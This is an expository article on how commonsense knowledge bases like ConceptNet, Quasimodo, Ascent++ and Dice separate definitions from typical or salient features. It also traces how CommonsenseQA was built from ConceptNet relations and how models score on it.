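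The theory was meant to explain why people agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is. Smith and colleagues suggested that people first compare all the features of the two words, whether defining or not. If the overall match is very good or very bad, they answer at once. If it is in between, they then compare only the defining features, which takes longer. A robin resembles the typical bird closely enough for a quick yes, but a chicken needs the second comparison.

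AnalogySpace resembles the first of these steps because it scores features by how well they fit a concept's overall pattern. It has no later step that considers only the defining features. The relation filter takes the place of that step, but it checks only the type of connection. ConceptNet does not record how defining a feature is.

Smith and colleagues held that features can be more or less defining. Other writers doubted that most everyday words have defining features at all. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. Some involve winning and losing, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does neither. Some need skill and others luck. He compared the similarities between games to those between family members, some of whom may have the same nose or the same walk even if no single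 feature is common to them all.

Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested this idea in *Family Resemblances*. They asked students to list the attributes of 20 members of each of six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles. Very few attributes applied to all 20 members of a category. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. The members that people considered most typical tended to share the most attributes with the rest.

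This is good evidence that people organise their ideas of categories around typical examples, but it doesn't prove that the words have no definitions, because a word can have both a strict definition and typical examples. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, such as 3 over 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition that both numbers meet equally well.

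"House" is probably easier to define than "game" but harder than "odd number". "A building that people live in" has awkward cases, such as houseboats and empty houses, but it would help almost anyone who didn't know the word. So the lack of a perfect definition doesn't explain ConceptNet's failure to give a good answer for "house". For "game", though, there may be no single defining feature for even a very good filter to find.

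### Sentences that allow exceptions

"Birds fly" is a generic sentence, one that makes a general claim without giving a number or proportion. It is true even though penguins can't fly, and its truth doesn't depend simply on how many birds fly. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has pointed out that people accept "ducks lay eggs", although only adult female ducks do, but reject "ducks are female", although more ducks are female than lay eggs. They also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although the vast majority of mosquitoes don't.

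Many statements in ConceptNet, such as Liu and Singh's example that people who fall off a bicycle get hurt, also allow exceptions. Most of the sentences behind ConceptNet 4 are generic in form, because the volunteers who wrote them were recording everyday knowledge and seldom added words like "usually" or "all". People normally talk about kinds of things this way, and "a hammer is for hitting nails" would sound odd with a percentage in it.

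Definitions often have the same grammatical form as generalizations that have exceptions. "A triangle has three sides" allows no exceptions and "a house has windows" allows many, but both become HasA assertions with the same frequency value. A reader can tell them apart only by already knowing about triangles and houses.

Wording gives a partial clue. The linguist John Lawler observed in the 1970s that "madrigals are polyphonic", "madrigals are popular" and "a madrigal is polyphonic" all sound normal, but "a madrigal is popular" sounds strange. The singular with "a" seems to suit features that belong to the nature of the thing. This clue would be hard to use in ConceptNet, because the software merges singular and plural when it forms concepts, and many of the site's templates had already put "a" in the sentence before the volunteer typed anything. It also wouldn't solve the original problem,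 since "a house has windows" sounds natural.

### Brachman's elephants and description logics

Researchers in artificial intelligence had argued about mixing definitions with typical features well before ConceptNet. In *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, Brachman (1985) criticised systems that describe a typical member of each category and let users cancel any property that does not apply in a particular case.

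Cancelling properties lets a system represent a three-legged elephant easily, but Brachman objected that the system then can't build a description whose meaning depends on its parts. Suppose it describes a triangle as a polygon that has three sides by default. A square could then be a triangle with that property cancelled. The system also couldn't conclude that a three-sided polygon is a triangle, because having three sides would no longer define a triangle.

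One response was to store definitions separately from other facts. Brachman and colleagues had already done this in KRYPTON, a system they described in 1983, and the approach became standard in description logics, a family of formal languages for describing concepts. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) explains the usual arrangement, in which the TBox contains the terminology and the ABox contains facts about individuals. "A triangle is a polygon with three sides" would go in the TBox, and "this road sign is a triangle" in the ABox.

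The terminology itself can contain two sorts of statement, which *Reasoning within Fuzzy Description Logics* (2011) writes with different symbols:

- Ferrari < SportCar is a specialisation. Every Ferrari is a sports car, but a sports car need not be a Ferrari.
- A := C is a definition. It makes A and C equivalent, so anything that is one is also the other. "Triangle := polygon with three sides" would be an example.

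A definition therefore allows inferences in both directions. It also lets a program classify new concepts. Doyle and Patil describe how classification places each concept above those with more specific definitions and below those with more general ones. Given definitions of "triangle" and "triangle with equal sides", the program can infer that the second is a kind of triangle without anyone entering the fact.

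A correct IsA assertion in ConceptNet usually states only that one concept is a kind of another, which isn't enough to define it. "A dog is an animal" is true of every dog but doesn't distinguish dogs from other animals. DefinedAs comes closest to a definition, though its documentation requires only that the two concepts "overlap considerably in meaning". Standard description logics separate facts about individuals from statements about every member of a class. "A house has windows" is neither, because it isn't about a particular house and isn't true of all houses.

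A description logic would keep "houses have windows" out of the definition of "house", but it could not easily accommodate most of what ConceptNet's volunteers wrote. Someone would also have to decide which statements are definitions for hundreds of thousands of entries. Doyle and Patil criticized the approach, arguing that the restrictions designers placed on the terminology, partly to keep classification fast, made such systems too weak for many of their intended uses.

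### How children learn to define words

The IQ test compared ConceptNet with young children, who may not distinguish defining features from typical ones the way adults do. Keil and Batterman (1984) studied this in *A Characteristic-to-Defining Shift in the Development of Word Meaning* by reading short stories to children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, aged about five to ten.

Each word had two stories. For "island", one story described a warm place with palm trees, which had typical features of an island but lacked the defining one because it had water on every side except one. The other described a place surrounded by water, with snow, apartment buildings and no plants. For "robber", in one story a smelly, mean man with a gun took a television that the child's parents had said he could have. In the other, a friendly woman took the toilet without permission. The researchers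 asked whether each place could be an island, or each person a robber, and why.

The youngest children tended to accept the story with the typical features and reject the one with the defining feature. By fourth grade, most judgements followed the definition. The change came at different ages for different words, so learning more about particular subjects seems a likelier cause than a single general advance in the children's reasoning.

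The experiment used words with fairly clear definitions, such as "island" and "uncle", and the children judged examples rather than composing definitions. The experiment also doesn't show that young children care only about appearances. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and Induction in Young Children*, showed four-year-olds a blackbird that looked like a bat. When told it was a bird, the children tended to expect it to behave like other birds.

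Young children often define a thing by saying what it is for. In an early intelligence test from 1908, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon expected six-year-olds to define familiar objects by their use, and nine-year-olds to give something better, such as a category or a description. Ruth Krauss's picture book *A Hole Is to Dig* (1952) is made up of children's definitions by use.

Giving a formal definition, which names a category and then adds a distinguishing clause, takes practice. Catherine Snow, who studied schoolchildren's definitions in the late 1980s, argued that children learn this skill largely through school, where teachers ask them to define words that everybody in the room already knows. A child who says that a chair is to sit on may still understand the word perfectly well.

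This supports the decision to permit UsedFor, which provides the kind of answer a four-year-old might give. It may also have made the test easier for ConceptNet, because a database of typical features is at less of a disadvantage against children who also rely on typical features than against older children. ConceptNet's lower IQ at older ages is only weak evidence for this, because any fixed set of answers would show a similar drop.

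### One point or two for "a dog is a pet"?

Ohlsson and colleagues weren't sure whether "a dog is a pet" should get one point or the full two. The question about dogs was their own, so they had no official answer to consult. They also say in their 2012 paper that the line between questions about meaning and questions about facts is not sharp in human thinking.

One point seems right by the traditional standard, since not all dogs are pets and "pet" doesn't distinguish a dog from a goldfish. But "a dog is an animal" doesn't distinguish them either, so a scorer who required a distinguishing feature would have to give that answer one point as well.

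Scoring on the Wechsler tests is more lenient than this. The general guidelines for the vocabulary test in Wechsler's scale for school-age children give two points, the full mark, for a good synonym, a major use, a main feature or a general category. Correct but vague or minor answers get one point. Under these guidelines, "animal" would earn two points as a general category, and the score for "pet" would depend on whether the scorer considered it an appropriate category for dogs.

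There is a decent case that "a dog is a pet" works as a definition. Most dogs that a four-year-old in Chicago knows are probably pets, and "pet" conveys more about them than "animal" does. Liu and Singh gave the link from dog to pet as an example of useful knowledge that WordNet lacks. But the entry *dog IsA pet* in Ascent++, a later knowledge base built from web text, has a typicality score of only 0.667 out of 1. Although that score reflects how people write about dogs, not how many dogs have owners, it still suggests that "pet" is an imperfect fit.

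The best score depends on what the test is supposed to measure. An examiner wants to know whether a child understands the word "dog", and an answer like "a pet" is fairly good evidence of that, so two points would be reasonable. If the aim is to find out whether ConceptNet can supply a definition, one point is fairer. A child who says "a pet" could probably add that dogs bark and have four legs, and point to one in the street, whereas ConceptNet's next answers were that dogs can be friendly and can swim.

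### Three alternatives to the eight-relation filter

The simplest alternative is to permit only IsA and DefinedAs. This would remove "houses have windows" and leave 101,154 of ConceptNet 4's positively scored English assertions, about 31% as many as the eight relations admit. Nearly all would be IsA assertions, because DefinedAs is rare. The answers would usually name a category, which is a good start on defining a noun like "dog".

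This filter would still admit "a dog is a pet" and the mislabelled claim that a pen is a kind of "write". It would also admit fragments, such as the IsA assertions in later ConceptNet data that link "repetition" to "a way of" and "sleeping" to "most often". It would discard good answers that use other relations, such as that a triangle has three sides or that an airplane is used to travel. And it would work poorly for words such as "painful" and "between", which don't name kinds of things.

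Some IsA assertions contain a whole definition. One volunteer entered that a marathon is a very long, exhausting race, which gives both the kind of thing it is and what sets it apart. But ConceptNet gives this assertion a weight of only 1, compared with 4.9 for "leather is a material", which at least seven volunteers supported. Ranking by repeated entries favours bare categories over full definitions, because many people will independently type "a material" but hardly anyone will type the same long phrase about marathons. AnalogySpace would probably have left out the marathon phrase, because it drops concepts that occur in very few assertions.

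Another option is to build the definition from two assertions, one for the kind and one for a distinguishing feature. A program could take "building" as the kind for "house", look up other buildings, and choose a feature that houses have and most of the others lack. "People live there" would be a better choice than "has windows", since schools and offices have windows too. The program could also use a wider range of relations, because it would test whether a feature is distinctive instead of relying on the relation's label.

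The program would need to make this comparison before smoothing. In the original scores of the earlier toy example, "IsA dwelling" distinguishes "house" from "school", but windows do not. Reducing the scores to one dimension makes the gap between the two concepts larger for windows (0.58) than for dwellings (0.42), so the program would choose windows as the distinguishing feature. Keeping more dimensions would reduce this problem.

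Gaps in the data would cause other mistakes. If nobody had entered that hospitals and schools have windows, windows would look distinctive of houses. A feature can also be distinctive without belonging in a definition, as in "a dog is an animal that chases postmen". ConceptNet 4 also has one node for all the senses of a word, so the program might combine a kind from one sense with a feature from another and define a dog as "a chap that barks".

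A dictionary gloss, the short definition printed beside a word, avoids most of these problems because a person has already chosen the kind of thing and its distinguishing feature and put them together in a sentence. WordNet's gloss for "house" would have been a much better definition than "Houses usually have windows", and WordNet also separates the building from the legislature. The program would still need to pick the right sense, but the most common one would usually be good enough for a children's test.

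But glosses can be hard to understand. WordNet defines a dog as a member of the genus *Canis*, probably descended from the common wolf, that humans have domesticated since prehistoric times. A four-year-old would find "a pet" much more helpful, though it is much less precise. Dictionaries also leave out most of the everyday facts that ConceptNet's builders wanted to collect.

The gloss is the best of the three for someone who just wants to know what a word means. It would have been useless for the IQ study, because the study was meant to test ConceptNet. A system could use glosses for questions about meaning and ConceptNet for everything else, but it would first have to identify which questions are about meaning. That is easy in the Vocabulary subtest, where every question is about meaning, but harder elsewhere, since "What is a house?" and "What is a house made of?" begin with the same four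 words.

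## Extracting commonsense from text: frequent, typical and salient facts

ConceptNet's volunteers wrote a lot about houses but very little about many other things. Chalier, Razniewski and Weikum noted in *Joint Reasoning for Multi-Faceted Commonsense Knowledge* (2020) that, apart from categories and links between words, ConceptNet's only statement about hyenas was that they laugh a lot. The web has far more text than volunteers could write, so later projects extracted facts from it automatically.

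This produced millions of statements, which the projects then had to rank. Frequency, or how often a statement appears in text, is the obvious measure, but it doesn't guarantee that a statement is typical of its concept, or salient, meaning quick to come to mind. Typicality and salience also differ, as Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2021) show with elephants in *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents*. Sleeping is typical because most elephants do it on most nights. Giving rides to tourists is more salient, though few elephants ever do it.

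### Why counting mentions goes wrong

People write about what is notable and leave out what their readers already know, so mentions in text are a poor guide to how common something is. Researchers call this reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for it in word counts from about a trillion words of web text and in the output of Knext, a program that extracts general statements:

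- Knext extracted the statement that people may have eyes nearly a million times. For spleens, the count was under 1,600.
- "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times on the web and "breathed" only 725,000 times.
- "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time".
- "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.
- Per mile travelled in the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

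Part of their explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People don't say "the man with two legs", because listeners assume a man has two. They also prefer to talk about interesting things, whether or not those things are common.

Reporting bias is probably especially bad for definitions. Writers rarely say that a house is a building, because they assume the reader knows. They are more likely to mention its windows, when a character opens or breaks one, or to say that it is haunted, because that makes a good story. Dictionaries and encyclopedias are an exception, since they are written to explain things.

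Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for facts that writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. But this method finds features that have exceptions. Hardly anyone writes "the house was not a building", for example, so the method would help little with definitions.

More text does not solve the problem either. In an evaluation of 480 Knext statements, people preferred those that the program had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetition made little difference. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found a similar bias in image captions. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection from the web, usefully described where things were in relation to each other. Models trained on more captions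 did not learn the missing skills by default, but asking annotators for the missing information helped. ConceptNet's prompts, such as "What kind of thing is it?", similarly led people to write down what they would otherwise leave unsaid.

### Quasimodo: facts taken from questions

A question can reveal what the person asking it takes for granted. "Why do dogs bark?" assumes that dogs bark, for example. Romero, Razniewski and colleagues (2019), in *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums*, used this idea to build Quasimodo, which works as follows:

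1. It enters the start of a question, such as "why do cats", into a search engine and records the suggested endings, such as "purr" and "like boxes". Adding one letter at a time brings up more suggestions. It also collects questions from forums such as Reddit and Quora.
2. It turns each question into a statement, so "why do men have nipples" becomes "men have nipples".
3. It splits the statement into a subject, a predicate and an object, as in (lion, hunts, zebra).
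4. It merges different forms of the same words and moves adverbs such as "sometimes" into a separate field.
5. It looks for support in Wikipedia, books, search results and image labels, and combines the evidence into a plausibility score.
6. It ranks the triples and groups similar ones, such as "hamsters are cute" and "hamsters are cute pets".

Google's suggestions supplied about 13 million questions, and the forums several million more. The finished knowledge base had 2.26 million triples about 80,000 subjects. The researchers wanted to keep out nonsense ("programmers eat python"), facts that are not typical ("programmers drink espresso") and facts that are not salient ("programmers visit restaurants").

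Quasimodo calculates typicality and salience from the plausibility scores:

- Typicality is the triple's score divided by the total score of all triples about the same concept.
- Salience is the triple's score divided by the total score of all triples with the same feature.

In a made-up example, "a house has windows" scores 0.6 and "a house is haunted" scores 0.3. The scores of all triples about houses add up to 3. Across all concepts, the scores for "has windows" add up to 6 and those for "is haunted" add up to 0.5. Typicality is a triple's score divided by the total for houses, so "has windows" is more typical of a house (0.2 against 0.1). Salience is the triple's score divided by the total for that property, so "is haunted" is more salient (0.6 against 0.1).

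The typicality formula measures how much of the evidence about houses concerns windows, not how many houses have them. The salience formula doesn't measure how many houses have a feature either. It rewards features that few other concepts have, which could help define a house, but it can also rank ghosts above living quarters. When crowd workers rated the results, the typicality ranking was clearly better for finding meaningful and typical statements. The salience formula gave mixed results even for finding salient ones.

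Questions also have a reporting bias. Nguyen and colleagues mention that a search engine completed "elephants eat" with "plastic" and "poop". People also seldom ask why a house is a building, though they may ask about a surprising category, as in "why are elephant seals mammals". Romero and colleagues were mainly interested in properties other than categories, because databases such as WordNet already covered categories well.

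Quasimodo outperformed ConceptNet and two other knowledge bases on a test based on Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without using five forbidden ones. The forbidden words are usually the strongest clues, and Quasimodo linked the target word to more of them across 578 cards. This is good evidence that it captures what people associate with a word, but, as in Verbosity, a good clue isn't necessarily a definition.

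### Ascent++: facts taken from web pages

Nguyen and colleagues built Ascent++ from ordinary statements instead of questions. They started with 365 million English web pages and used grammatical rules to extract about 8 billion statements. For each of roughly 10,000 concepts, the program kept only pages that contained between 3 and 40 statements about the concept and were similar enough to the concept's Wikipedia article. This helps separate the bus that carries passengers from the bus in a computer network.

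The selected pages yielded 165 million statements. Merging those with similar meanings, such as "elephants feed on grass" and "elephants consume grass", left 7.5 million, and cleaning reduced these to 2 million. Ascent++ also records details that don't fit into a triple, such as what elephants use their trunks for.

"Is" can introduce a category, a property or something done to the subject, so Ascent++ had to separate these uses. It assigned adjectives to HasProperty and passive verbs to another relation, and labelled the rest IsA. Many of the IsA statements were still wrong, so it kept only those whose main noun also appeared in one of ConceptNet's categories for the same concept. For example, it could keep "mammal" for an elephant because ConceptNet already listed "placental mammal" as a category. If ConceptNet had no entry for a concept, Ascent++ dropped all IsA statements about it.

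Even with 365 million web pages, Ascent++ relied on ConceptNet for the relation most useful in definitions, so it could also inherit ConceptNet's oddities. For example, ConceptNet 5.8 lists a house as "a good investment", which would make "investment" an acceptable category for a house.

Ascent++ calculates salience from frequency alone, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1 for each concept. Typicality also takes wording into account:

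typicality = 0.324 × modifier + 0.428 × frequency + 0.088 × neutrality

The modifier is 1 for "always", 0.8 for "usually" and 0.5 if no such word appears. Neutrality is 1 for statements without strong positive or negative feeling, which should reduce the advantage of sensational claims. Frequency still has the largest weight, so the typicality and salience scores are far from independent.

By this formula, a neutral statement without an adverb can score at most 0.678. If Ascent++'s website uses the same formula, the score of 0.667 for "a dog is a pet" is close to that maximum and doesn't mean that many dogs aren't pets.

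Nguyen and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge samples from several knowledge bases. The table gives the share of statements that most raters considered typical and the share of each concept's top ten statements that they considered salient.

| Knowledge base | Statements | Typical | Salient (top ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 0.5 million | 96.0% | 79.2% |
| Ascent++ | 2.0 million | 88.4% | 68.8% |
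| TupleKB (school science) | 0.3 million | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| Quasimodo | 6.3 million | 67.8% | 38.8% |

ConceptNet was still the best on both measures, although Ascent++ covered more of an independent collection of human-written facts. A fact can be typical without being salient. For example, TupleKB's top facts about elephants included that they have skin cells, which is true of every elephant but unlikely to be the first thing people would mention.

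To judge salience, raters were asked to imagine having two minutes to explain the concept to a child, which is close to asking for a definition. But they could also give an unfavourable answer if the information was uninteresting or too obvious, which could count against a definition such as "a house is a building".

### Dice: four scores for each statement

Chalier and colleagues thought that a single score was not enough. Their system, Dice, takes statements from an existing knowledge base and ranks them on four separate scales:

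- A statement is plausible if it is true of at least some instances in some context. Lions drink milk when they are cubs.
- It is typical if it is true of most instances. Most lions eat meat.
- It is remarkable if it sets the concept apart from closely related ones. Lions live in prides, unlike other big cats.
- It is salient if most people would list it among the concept's most notable traits. Lions hunt in packs.

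Dice compares each concept with its parent category and its siblings, which are the other members of that category. Logical rules connect the scales, including these:

- Typical(s, p) ⇒ Plausible(s, p)
- Typical(s, p) ∧ Remarkable(s, p) ⇒ Salient(s, p)
- Typical(parent, p) ⇒ Typical(child, p)
- Typical(sibling, p) ⇒ ¬Remarkable(s, p)
- ¬Plausible(sibling, p) ∧ Plausible(s, p) ⇒ Remarkable(s, p)

Here *s* is a concept and *p* a property. The second rule, for example, makes a property salient if it is both typical and remarkable.

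Each rule has a weight and allows exceptions. Each statement has a starting score on every scale, based on evidence such as its original confidence score and word similarity. Dice searches for the true and false labels that give the accepted statements and satisfied rules the highest total weight. To rank statements instead of only accepting or rejecting them, it allows labels between 0 and 1, then calculates how much a rejected statement's weight would have to increase for the best solution to include it. Statements that need a smaller increase rank higher.

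Crowd workers compared pairs of statements about the same concept on three of the scales and rated plausibility one statement at a time. The table shows how often the ranking of a pair by ConceptNet's confidence score, and by Dice, matched people's ranking. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time.

| Scale | ConceptNet's score | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 52% | 62% |
| Typical | 39% | 65% |
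| Remarkable | 52% | 69% |
| Salient | 54% | 65% |

ConceptNet's score was close to useless for this, and for typicality it was worse than guessing. The test used only about 60 pairs per scale, so the typicality result may be partly chance. Dice did better on every scale but still disagreed with people about a third of the time. It ranked "snakes bite" in the 72nd percentile for salience, which is reasonable, but "lawyers present cases" in only the 6th percentile for typicality.

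### Houses on the four scales

Chalier and colleagues give no scores for "house", but their definitions and rules suggest roughly where three statements would fall. The table is an illustration, not output from Dice.

| Statement | Plausible | Typical | Remarkable | Salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A house has windows | High | High | Low | Fairly high |
| A house is a building | High | High | Low | Uncertain |
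| A house is haunted | Fairly high | Low | High | Fairly high |

"Haunted" counts as plausible for houses because the definition allows for cultural contexts, and many people believe in haunted houses. It also counts as remarkable if Dice scores it as implausible for most other buildings, such as schools and barns.

For houses, "windows" and "building" score the same on the first three scales, because both are true of nearly all houses and neither distinguishes houses from schools. They might differ in salience, but "windows" could easily score higher. None of the four scales would reliably rank the start of a definition, such as "building", above a typical feature, such as "windows".

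The remarkability scale works against statements that name a thing's category. Every member of the category "building" is a building, so the rules prevent that fact from being remarkable for any member.

Combining typicality with remarkability would help to find the other half of a definition, what sets the thing apart. For a house, "people live in it" should score well on both. But so should "it has a bathtub", because most houses have one and few schools or barns do, even though a house without a bathtub is still a house.

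### Open predicates and fixed relations

Quasimodo takes its predicates from the text, so it has 78,636 of them, compared with ConceptNet's few dozen relations. These open predicates preserve distinctions that a fixed list loses, but they make filtering much harder. To remove parts from ConceptNet's answers, a filter mainly has to exclude HasA. With open predicates, it would have to recognise "have", "contain", "come with" and any other phrase people use for parts.

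A common solution is to translate open predicates into ConceptNet's relations. Romero and colleagues tried this on a later version of Quasimodo, using simple hand-written rules. The translated version kept only 7% of the 6.28 million triples and had just 14 relations.

The translation is often ambiguous. Romero and Razniewski (2023), in *Mapping and Cleaning Open Commonsense Knowledge Bases with Generative Translation*, give the example of (fish, swim in, the ocean), which could become either AtLocation or CapableOf. A location filter would keep the fact only if it became AtLocation. One method they tested used CapableOf whenever it had no better match, so (elephant, live in, Africa) could become (elephant, CapableOf, live in Africa). A filter that admits CapableOf but excludes locations would then keep this fact about location.

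Translating statements into ConceptNet's relations can also hide definitional information. "People live in houses" contains the most distinctive part of the definition of a house, but it would probably become (people, AtLocation, house), which the eight-relation filter from the IQ test would exclude. With open predicates, a filter could admit "live in" but reject "be found in".

Romero and Razniewski's own method trained a language model to do the translation. It raised the average typicality of Ascent++ statements from 2.31 to 2.88 on a scale from 0 to 4, partly because different phrases with similar meanings now counted as support for the same fact. But in a sample from Quasimodo, annotators found only 55% of the best version's translations close enough in meaning to the originals.

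Even a perfect translation would not separate definitions from typical features, because triangles "have" sides and houses "have" windows in ordinary English too.

### Language models as extractors and checkers

Recent projects often use language models to extract facts. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025) extracts triples from web-scale text without a fixed list of relations. By contrast, *Robust Misinformation Detection by Visiting Potential Commonsense Conflict* (2025) uses a separate prompt for each relation. The MadeOf prompt, for example, is used to find two things in an article where one is made of the other. This is like applying a relation filter before extraction, and it avoids translating the predicates later.

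A language model can also select which kinds of fact to keep. In *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026), a model produced 102,000 entries of cultural facts from about 650,000 passages. The aim was to keep widely accepted facts and leave out individual authors' opinions.

Other projects use models to check triples after extraction:

- *Robustness of Graph Self-Supervised Learning to Real-World Noise* (2026) has a model decide whether the source sentence supports each triple, and removes those that fail.
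- *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) requires two different models to approve each triple. This removed 1,843 triples and kept 6,157.
- *GraphMERT* (2025) separates the question of whether the source supports a triple from the question of whether the triple is well formed and uses its relation properly.

Checks like these could catch errors such as (desk, IsA, school), which ConceptNet's software produced from "Schools have desks". They would not remove "a house has windows", because the source supports it and the relation is right.

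The checkers are not free of reporting bias either. Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that earlier language models gave better estimates than raw text for common but unmentioned facts, but overestimated very rare ones. This bias matters even more when a model supplies the facts without any source text, as in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026).

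To check commonsense triples, *Less is More* (2025) prompts a model to rate each one from 0 to 1, based on whether the connection is accurate, significant and specific. Accurate triples that could be more specific or informative get only 0.7 to 0.8. A model might therefore score "a house is a building" lower than "a house has windows", because "building" is a broad category.

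## CommonsenseQA: a test made by removing the definitional relation

The filter in the IQ study included IsA because the researchers wanted definitions, but *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) left it out. The paper used ConceptNet to make a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, which later became a popular measure of common sense in language models. Most of the questions start from facts about where things are or what causes what, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model knows definitions than it might seem.

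### Discarding IsA and RelatedTo

Talmor and colleagues wanted questions that people could answer easily without reading a passage first, but that a program could not answer just by picking the most strongly associated word. They started with ConceptNet's 32 million triples and discarded four groups:

- Triples with very general relations, such as RelatedTo.
- Triples with relations that language researchers had already studied a lot, such as IsA.
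- Triples with a concept that was not in English or was longer than four words.
- Triples whose two concepts had very similar spellings.

Filtering left 236,208 triples with 22 relations. "CommonsenseQA" names only two of the discarded relations, RelatedTo and IsA. If the filtering began with the 36 core relations of ConceptNet 5.5, it must have removed twelve others.

IsA would also have been awkward for CommonsenseQA's format, in which several answer choices share the same relation but only one is correct. ConceptNet lists a dog as both an animal and a canine, and it is hard to write a question about dogs for which "animal" is right and "canine" is wrong.

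### From a river to a question

Each question began with a source concept and three other concepts that shared one relation to it. In the example that Talmor and colleagues give, the source is "river", the relation is AtLocation, and the three concepts are "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The rest of the work went to people they hired online:

1. A worker saw the four concepts, but not the relation, and wrote three questions that mentioned a river. Each question had to have a different one of the three concepts as its only right answer.
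2. For each question, the worker chose a fourth answer from ConceptNet, with the same relation to "river", and made up a fifth. Both had to be wrong.
3. Two other workers tried to answer the question. It stayed in the set if at least one of them got it right.

For "waterfall", the worker asked where on a river you could "hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day". The two extra wrong answers were "pebble" and "mountain". An upright cup catches only falling water, so you could not scoop from the river. Rain would also fill the cup on a bridge or in a valley, but the sunny day rules out rain.

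The question whose intended answer is "valley" is weaker. It describes someone crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body. The wet feet rule out "bridge" and the dry body rules out "waterfall", but a person wading across could be standing on either of the extra answers, "bank" and "island".

A relation filter would not help with these questions. It could limit the answers to places, but "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" all have the relation AtLocation. The IQ study's program had the same problem when choosing between a refrigerator and a stomach as the place where food goes.

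### The relations behind the questions

The table shows the ten relations that supplied the most questions, and whether the IQ study's Vocabulary filter permitted them.

| Relation | Share of questions | Permitted by the Vocabulary filter |
|---|---|---|
| AtLocation | 47.3% | No |
| Causes | 17.3% | Yes |
| CapableOf | 9.4% | Yes |
| Antonym | 8.5% | No |
| HasSubevent | 3.6% | No |
| HasPrerequisite | 3.3% | No |
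| CausesDesire | 2.1% | No |
| Desires | 1.7% | No |
| PartOf | 1.6% | No |
| HasProperty | 1.2% | Yes |

At least 68% of the CommonsenseQA questions came from relations that the Vocabulary filter excluded, and nearly half came from AtLocation alone. Both filters kept Causes, CapableOf and HasProperty, but only the Vocabulary filter kept the most important relation for definitions, and only the CommonsenseQA filter kept AtLocation, the most important one for places.

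UsedFor is missing from the top ten, so it supplied at most 1.2% of the questions. This is surprising because ConceptNet has many UsedFor assertions. Talmor and colleagues don't explain it.

The relation also influenced the questions less than the table suggests, because the writers never saw it. "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation triple but is about social convention. Another question, from a PartOf triple, asks what someone would wear as protection from a cannon, and the answer is "body armor". The triple was probably about another meaning of "cannon", an old piece of armour for the arm, but the writer took it to mean the gun.

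Talmor and colleagues checked 100 questions to see what kinds of knowledge a person would need to answer them. Many questions needed more than one kind:

| Knowledge needed | Share of the 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Where things are | 41% |
| Cause and effect | 23% |
| Parts | 23% |
| Purpose | 18% |
| Membership of a larger class | 17% |
| Social convention | 15% |
| Activities | 8% |
| Definition | 6% |
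| Preconditions | 3% |

Removing IsA triples did not remove the need for category knowledge. None of the questions came from an IsA triple, but 17% still required knowledge about categories. For example, a person may have to know that something is an animal to work out where it would be.

### Scores at release

Workers wrote 16,242 questions, of which 12,247 were included in the set described in the paper, at a cost of 33 cents each. The version that Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2019) released has 12,102. Ten of the 122 people who wrote questions produced more than 85% of the set, so it reflects the ideas and habits of rather few people.

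The best system in 2018 was BERT-large, a language model from Google that Talmor and colleagues trained further on their questions. They also ran an easier version of the test with random ConceptNet concepts as the wrong answers.

| System | Original wrong answers | Random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.9% | Not tested |
| BERT-large | 55.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT (2018) | 45.5% | 87.2% |
| Reading-comprehension model with web search results | 32.0% | 71.0% |
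| ConceptNet Numberbatch word vectors | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |

The wrong answers made the test hard. Numberbatch, which measures only how closely words are related, got more than half the questions right when the wrong answers were random, but did only a little better than guessing when they had the same relation to the source concept as the correct answer.

The model with web search results had 500 text snippets for each question, but they did not help much. Reporting bias may be part of the reason.

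BERT-large scored highest, at 77.7%, on questions whose wording gave a clue, such as a question about laughing with the answer "humor". It scored lowest, at 23.8%, on questions where the answer had to meet two conditions and a wrong answer met one of them. One such question asks how to enjoy something cool and sweet on a hot day, with "eat ice cream" as the answer and "fresh cake" among the alternatives. A definition is similar in that it must give both the kind of thing and a feature that distinguishes it.

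The human score is the majority vote of five people on each of 100 questions, so one person answering alone would probably score lower.

### Current scores and faulty questions

Models now do about as well as people. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested a range of models on 200 of the questions. Their own model, SII-Decision-27B, which chooses from a list of options without writing out any reasoning, scored highest at 91.0%. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, scored 90.5% with reasoning and 84.5% without. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both scored 86.5% without reasoning. With only 200 questions, each score could be off by four or five points, so the ranking of the top models is unreliable.

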